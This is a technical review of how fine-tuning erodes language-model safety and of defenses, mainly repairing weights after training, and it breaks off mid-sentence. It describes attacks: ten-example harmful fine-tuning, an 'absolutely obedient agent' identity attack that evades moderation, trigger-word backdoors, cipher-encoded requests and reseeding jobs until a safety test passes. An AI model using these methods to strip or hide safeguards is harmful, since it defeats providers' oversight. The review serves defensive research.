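# Repairing a model's weights after fine-tuning, compared with other defenses for fine-tuning services

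## How does fine-tuning weaken a model's safety, and when can a defense act?

Companies that develop large language models let customers fine-tune them, or train them further, on their own data. This often makes a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Repair methods aim to restore the model's safety behavior by changing its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) after fine-tuning. Other defenses prepare the model before fine-tuning, screen the customer's data, or alter the training run itself.

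### What the extra training changes

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, some of it harmful. In safety training, the developer then trains the model on conversations in which a refusal follows a harmful request, or collects human judgments about which of two answers is better and rewards the model for producing the preferred kind. The resulting aligned model answers ordinary questions but declines to, say, write malware, although most of what it learned about malware is still in its weights.

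Fine-tuning is more training on a smaller, specialized dataset. Each example contains a user's message u, the answer a that the model should give, and usually a system prompt s (standing instructions that apply to the whole conversation). Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the goal of the training as

$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

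where θ stands for the weights of the aligned model, Δθ for the change that fine-tuning makes to them, and m for the number of examples. In words, the training looks for the change that makes the m desired answers as probable as possible. Nothing in the sum concerns refusals, unless the user happens to include some. A change that fits the user's answers and also weakens refusals therefore costs nothing.

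Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs fewer resources. It keeps the original weights fixed and trains two thin matrices for each layer it adapts, whose product is added to the layer's original weights. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix and a rank (the width of the thin matrices) of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

In a fine-tuning service, the provider does this work on its own servers. The user uploads examples, then sends requests to the customized model over the internet without receiving its weights. When Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's service in 2023, the only training setting they could control was the number of epochs, or passes through the data. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) listed OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon as companies that offered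 such customization or planned to. OpenAI is now leaving this market. According to its *Deprecations* page, it closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers on May 7, 2026, and active customers can start new jobs only until January 6, 2027. Google and Amazon still offered managed fine-tuning after that announcement, according to the software company Tessl.

### Harmful examples in the upload

One threat is a user who slips harmful examples into the training data. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes this threat using the poison ratio p, the share of harmful examples in the uploaded data. Such a user may want a model that no longer refuses. Huang and colleagues also consider a user who wants to get the provider into legal trouble, since the harmful answers come from the provider's servers. They think users more often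 include harmful examples by accident, because they gather data carelessly and never filter it.

Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attack needs very little harmful data. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service on ten harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Five epochs of training cost less than $0.20. They then sent the model 330 other harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5. The share with the worst grade rose from 1.8% before fine-tuning to 88.8% after. On Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, training on ten examples took only five weight updates and raised the share from 0.3% to 50.0%. In their brief for Stanford HAI, the researchers suggest that the training removed a guardrail and exposed what the model could already do. That is more plausible than the model having learned new content, since ten examples can hardly teach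 it the contents of 11 categories of prohibited use.

Another attack used ten handwritten conversations with no openly harmful content. In them, the model took on the identity of an "absolutely obedient agent" or answered an innocent request after promising to obey. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of them. After ten epochs of fine-tuning, the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers given the worst grade had risen from 0% to 87.3%. So p can be zero by any ordinary reading of the data even when the user is an attacker.

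These figures are now historical. Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about the attacks before publishing. OpenAI scheduled the fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo for removal on October 23, 2026.

### Harmless data from an honest user

The other threat involves no bad intent. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo for one epoch on Alpaca, a widely used set of general instructions and answers, and the share of the model's answers that received the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. The attacks caused much larger increases, but this threat is harder to prevent because, as *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out, harmless examples pass through tools that screen for toxic content.

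In September 2026, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues published a broader set of measurements in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, which presents SafeTune, a software library for comparing defenses on the same models. They fine-tuned four openly available models with LoRA on up to five kinds of harmless data, for one epoch each. They then measured the refusal rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model declines, averaged over seven test sets. Of the 16 fine-tuned models, 15 refused less often than before. The table gives the change in percentage points.

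| Model | Refusal rate before | Math | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Fine-tuning on math data lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests by 0 to 5.6 points, and general instructions lowered it by 26 to 44. The effect of code data varied most between models, with a drop of 0.3 points for Qwen3-4B and 64.5 for Llama-3.2-3B, which then refused only 13.6% of harmful requests. A provider therefore can't predict the loss of safety from the subject of the uploaded data alone and has to test the finished model.

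Each of these numbers comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. The scoring method also differs between test sets. After medical fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B declined 79.5% of the requests in the HarmBench test set but only 22.1% of those in AdvBench, the only set that Seth and colleagues scored by looking for stock refusal phrases at the start of an answer. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) warns that text matching undercounts refusals in fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning changes their style, and uses another language model as the judge instead. If the true AdvBench figure were as high as the HarmBench one, the average loss from medical fine-tuning would shrink from 23.8 points to about 16. But one test set out of seven can shift the average by at most 14.3 points, so scoring errors on AdvBench alone can't explain the losses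 from fine-tuning on general instructions.

The evidence that fine-tuning on math causes only small safety losses is weaker. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety loss in two models after LoRA fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. One of those models was also Llama-3.1-8B. Seth and colleagues used a single, fairly gentle training recipe, and they say that longer training or full fine-tuning might change the pattern.

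The way a model is fine-tuned strongly affects how much safety it loses. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on Alpaca and measured the share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer, which was 6.2% at the start. Full fine-tuning on just 100 examples raised it to 75.4%. With LoRA, it fell to 2.4% after 100 examples but reached 44.8% after 5,000, so LoRA delayed the damage without preventing it. The full fine-tuning run also harmed the model's general ability, lowering its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%. Qi and colleagues had also found that a higher learning rate (larger steps in each update) and smaller batches tend to make the safety loss worse.

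Still, fine-tuning weakened refusals far more than knowledge. To explain this, Guo and colleagues argue that the fine-tuned model still detects that a request is harmful, and that the training mainly disturbs the last layers, where this information turns into a refusal. When they decoded the model's internal state layer by layer, the signal for refusing still grew toward the output, but the signal for complying grew more. Copying the final layer's state from the aligned model restored 96.9% of the original tendency to refuse. I would not put much weight on this figure, because the final layer's state almost completely determines the next word, so copying it was bound to restore most of the refusal.

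The recovery experiment is better evidence. Ten safety examples were enough to bring unsafe answers back to 0% after the 100-example runs, and 50 were enough after the 5,000-example runs. A model that had lost the underlying knowledge would presumably need more.

This matters because repair is easier if the safety behavior is still partly there. But the picture is contested. Seth and colleagues cite work finding that the weight changes behind safety and ordinary ability do not separate cleanly. If so, an edit aimed at one will disturb the other.

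### How to measure safety and usefulness together

Most experiments on these defenses measure both safety and performance on the user's task. The usual safety measure is the harmful score, the share of test answers that a classifier judges unsafe. Qi and colleagues report the share of answers given the worst grade, and Guo and colleagues report an "attack success rate". Both are versions of the harmful score, but they use different judges and test requests, so scores from different papers aren't directly comparable.

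The refusal rate is not simply the reverse of the harmful score, because a response can be neither a refusal nor harmful. When Seth and colleagues asked a medically fine-tuned model how a nurse could take controlled drugs from a cabinet without leaving a record, it kept repeating a stock sentence about regulations. A high refusal rate can also mean that the model has started to refuse harmless requests. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts this over-refusal as a form of safety drift, alongside the loss of refusals.

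Task accuracy measures how well the fine-tuned model does the job the user trained it for, such as the share of math problems where it gets the correct final answer. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to classify the sentiment of sentences and mixed in more and more harmful examples. The harmful score rose steeply while task accuracy barely changed, so a user who checked only task accuracy would not notice the problem.

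A defense can also achieve a low harmful score by ruining the model, since a model that outputs nonsense gives no harmful advice. In the SafeTune comparison, a method called SCRUB reduced accuracy on grade-school math to zero, which a safety test alone would not have revealed. Huang and colleagues therefore require a defense to keep harmfulness low after fine-tuning and to keep performance on the user's task, which is what the user is paying for, about where it would have been without the defense.

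Even together, the two measures cover only the requests that someone thought to test. After Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions, its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. But it refused none of the prompts that invited unlawful discrimination in lending, and 95.8% of its answers to them contained justifications such as the applicant's sex or religion, up from 66.7% before fine-tuning. A malicious user can also hide the damage with a backdoor, which is bad behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. After Qi and colleagues built one into GPT-3.5 Turbo, 4.2% of its answers to plain harmful requests got the worst grade, compared with 63.3% when the requests included three trigger words.

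### The moments at which a defense can act

A fine-tuning job passes through a fixed sequence of steps, and each family of defenses belongs to one of them:

- **Before the upload:** hardening gives the model extra safety training, before any user data arrives, so that later fine-tuning damages its refusals less.
- **On the data:** data filtering removes or down-weights uploaded examples that seem likely to damage safety.
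- **During training:** in-training defenses change the user's run itself, for instance by mixing in safety examples or limiting how far the weights can move.
- **After training:** repair edits the finished weights to bring the safety behavior back.
- **While serving:** the provider leaves the weights alone and steers the model's internal activity as it answers, or filters the requests and answers.

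Researchers divide the stages slightly differently. Huang and colleagues count data filtering as part of the fine-tuning stage, and *Surgery* (2026) adds an earlier stage, in which the developer removes harmful text before the model's first training. The labels can also mislead, because Seth and colleagues use "harden" for defenses that act during the user's training run but include Vaccine, which Huang and colleagues place before the upload.

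When a defense acts also determines how often the provider has to run it. Hardening happens once and serves every later customer, while the other defenses must run again for each job or request. According to Huang and colleagues, providers did not usually repeat safety training after a user's fine-tuning, partly because the full alignment dataset is too large to run through for every customer and partly because the extra training may undo some of what the customer wanted. Repair by direct arithmetic on the weights is an attempt to avoid that repeated training. In SafeTune, such a patch takes seconds, compared with hours for a defended training run, but it needs reference copies of the model from before the user's fine-tuning and with safety training applied.

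## What does the provider of a fine-tuning service control?

The provider of a fine-tuning service can inspect and change everything between the customer's upload and the model's answers, including the finished weights. OpenAI and Microsoft both document safety checks on fine-tuning jobs and reject jobs that fail them. They could also repair the model by changing its weights.

### From upload to monitoring

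The customer starts a job by supplying a file of example conversations. According to OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, the file needs at least ten, the same number that Qi and colleagues used in their attacks. The customer also picks the model to train, which can be one they have already fine-tuned. If the first job weakened the model's refusals, the provider will miss that damage unless it compares the second job's result with the aligned model, not just with the model the second job started from.

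The provider next checks the training data. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the company screens the file for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds content above a set severity level, it fails the job before training starts, tells the customer which categories caused the failure and charges nothing. OpenAI also blocks files. In the forum thread *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a customer quoted an error message that the file had "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies" or tried to produce outputs that do. OpenAI's public moderation tool had flagged none of the customer's examples, so a customer can't reliably predict whether a file will be accepted.

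The provider runs every weight update during training and could apply an in-training defense. It knows the number of epochs, the batch size, the learning rate and the random seed (the number that fixes the order of the data and other random choices in a run). OpenAI also saves a usable copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each epoch and keeps the last three. If a provider repaired only the final model, the customer could still call an unrepaired checkpoint.

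The provider then tests the trained model. OpenAI's tests cover 13 categories, including hate, instructions for self-harm, illicit advice and sexual content involving minors. Each category has a fixed pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks the model if too many answers in any one category fail. Microsoft simulates conversations with the model and looks for the same four kinds of harm as in the data check. Customers can't change Microsoft's thresholds for this test, even if they have permission to loosen the content filter on a deployed model. Microsoft records only whether the model may be deployed.

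A job log in another forum thread, *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, gives an idea of the timing. OpenAI validated the files in seven seconds and trained a small model in 47 minutes. The safety test then failed three times because of an internal error, so the job failed even though the training had succeeded.

If the model passes the release test, the customer receives a model name to use in requests. Every request goes through the provider's servers, where the provider can filter requests and answers, change the weights or withdraw the model. For GPT-5, OpenAI sorts requests by risk and may hold back an answer while it runs more checks. An organization that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets a warning, and OpenAI ends its access if the requests continue, usually after seven days. OpenAI can also block a single end user if the customer's application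 attaches an identifier to each person's requests. But OpenAI wrote these rules for GPT-5, and its guide lists only GPT-4.1 models for supervised fine-tuning, so the rules are weak evidence that monitoring would catch a fine-tuned model that had wrongly passed the release test.

### Where a repair step would fit

A repair step would come after training and before the release test, because a test result applies only to the weights that the provider tested. If a model fails and the provider then edits its weights, the provider has to run the test again.

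The provider could repair every model or only those that fail a first test. Repairing every model is simpler and also helps when the test misses a problem. But it changes models that needed no repair, and some of their customers would lose task accuracy without any benefit. Repairing only the models that fail avoids this loss but relies on the first test to find them.

The provider has most of what it needs to repair a model, since it holds both the fine-tuned weights and the aligned model that training started from. It usually lacks a good measure of performance on the customer's task. OpenAI and Microsoft accept an optional validation file of examples held out from training, and a provider could compare the model's performance on this file before and after the repair. The comparison would reveal a repair that ruined the model, but it might miss a small loss on the cases the customer cares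 about most, so the customer should also be able to test the repaired model.

Neither company mentions repairing weights in its documentation of these checks. Both ask the customer to work on the training data instead. Microsoft's sample message asks the customer to review the training set and resubmit the job. OpenAI reports the failed categories and suggests adding training data, with ideas drawn from its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, so in effect the customer has to do some safety training.

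### What rejection and repair mean for an honest customer

A customer may upload ordinary instructions and answers, with nothing harmful in them, and still get a model that fails the safety test for "Violence" and "Self Harm". The advice to review the data helps little, because there is no harmful example to remove. The SafeTune experiments showed that harmless instructions can weaken refusals by themselves. The customer could add refusals to the data or train more gently, but would have to guess how much of either is enough. Microsoft doesn't charge for a failed run, so the customer mainly loses time. With repair, the provider would do this work instead. It can see the test answers and knows how it trained the model to refuse.

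Repair can't help a customer whose job fails at the data check, because no trained model exists yet. Ayala (2025) described such a case in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, a question on Microsoft's support forum. Microsoft had rejected a file with 70 violations for violence, but the flagged examples were essential to the classifier the organization wanted to build. The organization already had approval to change the content filters on deployed models and asked whether it could do the same for training. *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system* describes the same problem at OpenAI for an academic who was training a model to classify political discourse, although the same task had worked with GPT-3.5.

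A provider that trusted its repair could use a more lenient data check. It could train on the violent examples, repair any damage to the model's refusals, and use the release test to decide whether to release the model. This seems reasonable for a classifier, since the desired answers are labels and the violence is only in the text to be labeled. But the repaired model might refuse to classify violent texts.

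One clear advantage of rejection for the provider is that an attacker whose model fails the test gets no model back. A provider that repairs every failed model also returns repaired models to attackers, and can then rely only on the second test to catch those that are still harmful.

### How reliable is the release test?

Test results can vary between runs on the same model and between models trained in the same way. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) examined 150 fine-tuned checkpoints of two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. They trained each model for five epochs on general instructions and repeated every run with five random seeds. They sent each checkpoint 440 unsafe requests and had another language model judge whether the answers gave substantial help.

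Fine-tuning raised the harmful score substantially in every case, but the size of the increase was less certain. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B after four epochs scored anywhere from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. Even repeated tests of a single checkpoint gave different scores, because models normally generate text with some randomness. This spread was generally wider for fine-tuned models than for the originals. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, from 0 to 0.7 increased the average harmful score of the Llama models but had no clear effect on the Mistral models.

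The experiment does not show how often a provider's own test would give the wrong result, because models that help with three quarters of unsafe requests would fail any sensible test, whether they score 0.73 or 0.82. Chance matters for models close to the threshold, and so does the number of test requests. OpenAI's guide gives neither its thresholds nor the number of requests. Suppose a provider sends 100 requests per category and fails a model that gives more than five unsafe answers. A model with a true rate of 4% would fail about 21% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 8% would pass about 18% of the time. With 1,000 requests and the same 5% limit, these figures drop to about 5% and well under 1%.

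Testing many categories makes wrongful failures more common. If the model with a true rate of 4% faced 13 separate categories of 100 requests each, it would pass all of them only about 5% of the time. An attacker can also exploit chance by resubmitting the same file with new seeds until a model passes. Similarly, a provider that keeps adjusting a repair until the retest comes out well may end up with a lucky result and a model that is no safer. The provider should therefore limit the number of attempts and reserve some test requests that it doesn't use in the repair.

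In the forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals, previously passed on exactly same dataset*, a customer reported that a dataset that had previously passed OpenAI's safety test now failed with the same seed and settings. According to the reply, OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again, which suggests that the failure came from a fault in the service rather than from noise.

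### What auditing agents add

More test requests reduce the effect of chance, but they don't help if the model misbehaves only when someone asks in a special way. For example, an attacker can teach a model to give harmful answers only to requests in a secret code. The model then passes a release test in plain English, and the provider doesn't know to repair it.

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tried a more flexible check in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*. They gave Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic's language model, access to the uploaded data and let it question the model before and after fine-tuning. Claude could also write code, run a standard set of 330 harmful requests, and adapt those requests to a suspected attack. It ended each audit by giving the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

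The researchers tested this on eight attacks that had evaded the existing defenses and on five benign jobs. They had run all 13 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Each job went through 20 independent audits, which makes 160 for the attacks and 100 for the benign jobs. The table gives the share of attack audits that detected the attack, depending on how many false alarms the provider accepts.

| What the auditing agent could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
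|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harmful requests only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, plus harmful requests adapted to the suspected attack | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| Ten audits reviewed by a further agent, with training data and questions | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

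The test in the first row is the closest to an ordinary release test, and it caught few attacks. Adapting the requests helped a lot. In one audit, the agent worked out a letter-substitution code from three training examples and used it to ask both models how to make a bomb. The original model gave a confused reply, while the fine-tuned model answered in code, which the agent decoded. The agent had the most trouble with a model trained only on number sequences generated by a misaligned model, because nothing in the data hinted at the problem.

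The false-alarm rates are less reliable than the detection rates. A 1% false-alarm rate is one of 100 benign audits, and with all tools, allowing that one false alarm raises detection from 6.2% of attacks to 56.2%. The group of agents detected 49.4% with no false alarms, which looks more dependable, but five benign jobs can't represent the variety of a real service. Egler and colleagues consider the method unready for production because an attacker would still get through about half the time. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from mid-2025, so newer models would presumably do better.

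Even a 1% false-alarm rate would be a burden if attacks are rare. Suppose one job in 1,000 is an attack. Among 10,000 jobs, the agent with all tools would catch about six of the ten attacks and also flag about 100 honest jobs. If the provider rejected every flagged job, most of the rejected jobs would be honest ones.

Repair could reduce the harm from such false alarms. Some of those in the experiment had a real basis. A model fine-tuned on Kashmiri text occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, and the agents also found weakened safeguards in other benign models. Flagging these models is an error if the provider wants to catch attackers, but they are the models that repair is meant for. Because the agent explains its score, a provider could reject jobs that contain a hidden code or a trigger and repair models whose refusals had only weakened. Egler and colleagues did not test this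 combination.

### Who offers fine-tuning now, and who keeps the weights

On July 2, 2026, as part of its withdrawal from fine-tuning, OpenAI stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI could still repair the fine-tuned models in place, but that would change their behavior after customers have already tested them and built them into products.

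Microsoft is still extending its service. In late 2025, it added open models, including Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. In February 2026, it announced that current customers could keep training GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini (davevoutila, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, 2026). By May, it had made reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5, in which the model learns from scores on its own answers, generally available with restricted access (Microsoft, 2026).

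Amazon Bedrock offers fine-tuning of Amazon's own Nova models, several of Meta's Llama models and Anthropic's older Claude 3 Haiku, according to AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*. In February 2026, Amazon extended reinforcement fine-tuning to open-weight models from OpenAI and Qwen, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026). Google also continued to offer fine-tuning after OpenAI's announcement.

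Newer services focus on open-weight models, and they differ in who holds the fine-tuned weights. The data company Snowflake offers hosted training in public preview, as described in its *Cortex Training*. Customers can write their own training loops, but the weights stay inside Snowflake's managed environment, according to the Japanese announcement, *Cortex Trainingの概要*. Snowflake could therefore still repair and test a model after training, before customers use it.

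The cloud company Crusoe lets customers download the weights of the models they fine-tune. Customers choose an open-weight model, upload data and can run the resulting model on Crusoe's servers or anywhere else, as reported in Help Net Security's *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development* (2026). Crusoe advertises this as a benefit because the customer owns the model and can move it to another host.

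Tinker, a service from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives users control of both the training and the weights. Launched in October 2025, it lets developers fine-tune open-weight models with simple Python commands while the company runs the hardware, according to InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025). Thinking Machines' documentation page *Manage Checkpoints* describes one command that exports the trained weights and another that returns a download link for each file. Users can then merge the weights into a complete standalone model or keep them as a small LoRA add-on to the original, and publish either one on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models.

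A Tinker user can save a copy of the model at any step and query it during training, so there is no obvious moment for a release test. Thinking Machines could repair and test each copy at export, before it creates the download links. This would be its last chance to act, because after the download the user can change the weights again without the company's permission.

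## How does repair after fine-tuning work, and what does it need?

The simplest repair methods only do arithmetic with stored copies of the model. Others use harmful requests to find the weights that need changing, or briefly train the model on refusals.

### Arithmetic with a safety vector

A safety vector is the weights of a safety-trained copy of a model minus the weights of a copy without that training, with one difference for each weight. Adding or subtracting such differences to change what a model does is called task arithmetic. *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (Bhardwaj, Anh and Poria, 2024) uses it for repair in a method called RESTA.

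They treat the user's change Δθ to the aligned weights θ as the sum of two parts, namely the learning that the task needed and a step backward along the safety vector v:

$$\Delta\theta = \Delta\theta_{\text{task}} - \lambda v$$

Here λ is the amount of safety lost. The repair adds the safety vector back with a strength γ:

$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta + \Delta\theta + \gamma v = \theta + \Delta\theta_{\text{task}} + (\gamma - \lambda)\, v$$

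If γ equals λ, only the task learning remains. A smaller γ leaves some of the damage, while a larger one moves the model further in the direction of safety than the aligned model. Nobody can observe λ directly, so Bhardwaj and colleagues used γ = 0.5 for every task. In one test on a model trained on Chinese instructions, task performance stayed close to its original level up to about γ = 1.

The safety vector should capture only safety. To isolate it, Bhardwaj and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers, which removed its refusals but left most of its other abilities, and subtracted the copy's weights from the original's. Subtracting the weights of a raw text-prediction model instead would also capture everything the chat model learned about being helpful. The researchers made one vector for LoRA and one for full fine-tuning, and reused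 each for all tasks. They also tried setting a random 30% of the user's weight changes to zero and enlarging the rest to compensate.

In 2024, RESTA with this extra step lowered the average harmful score from 18.6% to 5.1% on versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat trained with LoRA on five harmless datasets. Task scores fell by about one point. The harmful score comes from three sets of test questions that were not used to make the safety vector.

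Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, made a different assumption. They suspected that a LoRA update weakens safety when it points in directions that the safety training did not use. For each layer, they compute the difference V between the aligned and unaligned weight matrices and replace the user's update ΔW with its projection:

$$\Delta W' = V (V^{\top} V)^{-1} V^{\top} \Delta W$$

A projection keeps the part of the update in the directions covered by V and discards the rest. For the unaligned weights, Hsu and colleagues used the base model that Meta publishes alongside the chat model. Using a copy fine-tuned on harmful examples instead gave almost the same results.

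### The same repair with two weights

A model with two weights illustrates the difference between adding and projecting. The aligned model is at (0, 0), the safety vector is (3, 4), and the user's update is (−2, 1).

To project the update onto the safety vector, first work out how much of the safety vector it contains:

$$\frac{(-2)(3) + (1)(4)}{3^2 + 4^2} = \frac{-2}{25} = -0.08$$

Multiplying (3, 4) by −0.08 gives (−0.24, −0.32). This has a length of 0.4, compared with about 2.24 for the original update, so the projection has removed most of the task learning. What remains still points away from the safety vector, so if the projection made the model safer, it did so by removing the rest of the update.

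Adding half the safety vector gives (−2, 1) + (1.5, 2) = (−0.5, 3). This keeps the movement at right angles to the safety vector, which is where the task learning lies if RESTA's assumption holds. But the user's update had removed only 0.08 of the safety vector, so adding 0.5 overshoots by 0.42. Adding 0.08 would have given (−1.76, 1.32), which keeps the task movement and restores only what was removed.

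This is only an illustration. A real model has billions of weights, and nobody knows beforehand which directions the task needs. Researchers also disagree about whether safety has directions of its own at all. Besides, Safe LoRA normally replaces the exact projection with an approximation that is faster to compute:

$$\Delta W' = \frac{V V^{\top}}{\lVert V \rVert_F}\, \Delta W$$

The denominator is the overall size of V, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. On an Nvidia H100 chip, computing the approximate matrix that multiplies ΔW took 0.0086 seconds, compared with 2.17 seconds for the exact one. The approximation also changes how strongly the method shrinks the update, because its result depends on the length of the safety vector. In the example, the approximation gives (−1.2, −1.6), which is five times the exact projection. If the safety vector were (0.3, 0.4), which has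 the same direction, the approximation would give half the exact projection.

### Repairing only the layers that drifted

Projecting every layer would remove too much of what the model learned from the fine-tuning task, so Safe LoRA projects only the layers where the cosine similarity between the update and its projected version is below a threshold. The similarity is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In the two-weight example it is 0.18, so a threshold of 0.35 would trigger the projection.

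Hsu and colleagues used that threshold on Llama-2-7B-Chat after training the model on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples. It selected seven layers for projection, about 11% of those with a LoRA update. The average harmfulness rating, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 2.63 to 1.30, while the summary quality score fell only from 50.7% to 49.8%. Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed projections in about 35% of the layers, so a provider would have to tune the threshold for each model.

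They also trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples alone and then projected every layer. The repaired model scored almost the same as the original aligned model on safety and general ability, as one would expect if the repair had undone the fine-tuning. That is a good outcome against an attacker, but an honest customer would lose the fine-tuning they paid for.

*SafeMERGE* (2025) uses a similar test to find the layers that drifted but then merges them with the same layers of a safety-trained model. In its simplest form, a merge is a weighted average:

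$$W' = a\, W_{\text{fine-tuned}} + (1 - a)\, W_{\text{safe}}$$

With a = 0.5 and the aligned model as the safe one, the two-weight example would end at (−1, 0.5). The merge halves the user's update in every direction, so it keeps more task learning than the exact projection but also half of the safety loss. Layers that pass the test keep the user's full update.

The choice of reference model may not matter much for finding these layers. For Qwen-2, *SafeMERGE* built Safe LoRA's safety directions once with the base model and once with a model trained on 500 safety examples. Most of the projections were identical, and the main difference was in the right threshold.

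### Using harmful examples to find the change

A repairer without an unaligned copy can instead use harmful examples to find out which weights produce harmful answers. Antidote, which Tiansheng Huang and others published in 2025, then prunes these weights, meaning that it sets them to zero. As Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SLDR*, describe it, Antidote ranks the weights by an importance score called Wanda, which multiplies the size of each weight by the size of the signals it receives:

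$$s_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert$$

X_j is the signals arriving at input j while the model processes the examples. A weight with a high score contributes a lot to the model's output on these examples. The method needs no reference copy of the model, but it sets the weight to zero instead of restoring the value it had in the aligned model. If the weight also served the user's task, or an ability the model had before fine-tuning, pruning damages that too.

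*Panacea* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested Antidote on Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on grade-school math with poison ratios from 0 to 0.2. Antidote lowered the average harmful score from 40.3% to 22.3%, while task accuracy stayed about the same, going from 15.8% to 16.3%.

The researchers who developed Panacea got the idea from a cruder experiment. They added random noise to all the weights of a fine-tuned model and found that its harmful score fell. Its task accuracy also fell, to 0.7% with the strongest noise. So they looked for a perturbation, a small change to the weights, that would disrupt the harmful answers without reducing task accuracy.

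Let h(w) be the model's loss on a set of harmful examples, which is low when the model readily gives the harmful answers. To make those answers less likely, a perturbation ε should raise h as much as possible without exceeding a maximum size ρ. The steepest way up is along the gradient ∇h, which gives

$$\varepsilon = \rho\, \frac{\nabla h(w)}{\lVert \nabla h(w) \rVert}$$

Panacea recomputes this perturbation at every step of the user's training run. It also changes what the training aims for. If g(w) is the loss on the user's data, the training minimizes

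$$g(w) - \beta\,[\,h(w + \varepsilon) - h(w)\,]$$

The second term favors weights where the perturbation will raise the harmful loss a lot, and β controls how much this term counts. When training ends, Panacea adds the last perturbation to the weights. On the Llama-2-7B models that Wang and colleagues had trained on math, Panacea lowered the average harmful score from 40.3% to 19.1%. Task accuracy was 16.2% with Panacea and 15.8% without it.

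Panacea is therefore only partly a repair. It searches for the perturbation during training, which requires the user's data and about 1,000 harmful examples. Each step requires three gradients instead of one. When *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured the extra computing time for a model with 7 billion weights, Panacea added 33.8 GPU hours (hours of work for one graphics processor) to a training run that otherwise took 14.5.

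A provider might get nearly the same protection with less computation by training the model in the ordinary way and computing a single perturbation at the end, which would take minutes and require no user data. With a poison ratio of 0.1, the model trained with Panacea still had a harmful score of 44.3% before the final perturbation and 20.1% after it, so the special training alone achieved very little. Making β ten times smaller raised the final score only to 22.5%.

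### Retraining on a few refusals

The most obvious repair is to repeat a little of the safety training. Ten safety examples were enough in the recovery experiment by Guo and colleagues, and *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) reduced the number to one.

Their method, One-shot FT, trains the fine-tuned model for ten epochs on a single request and refusal. The request asks how to bypass system security checks, and the answer declines and advises the user to follow security guidelines. To find this example, the researchers collected 256 harmful requests and had Llama-2-7B-Chat write the refusals. They then searched for the example s that minimizes

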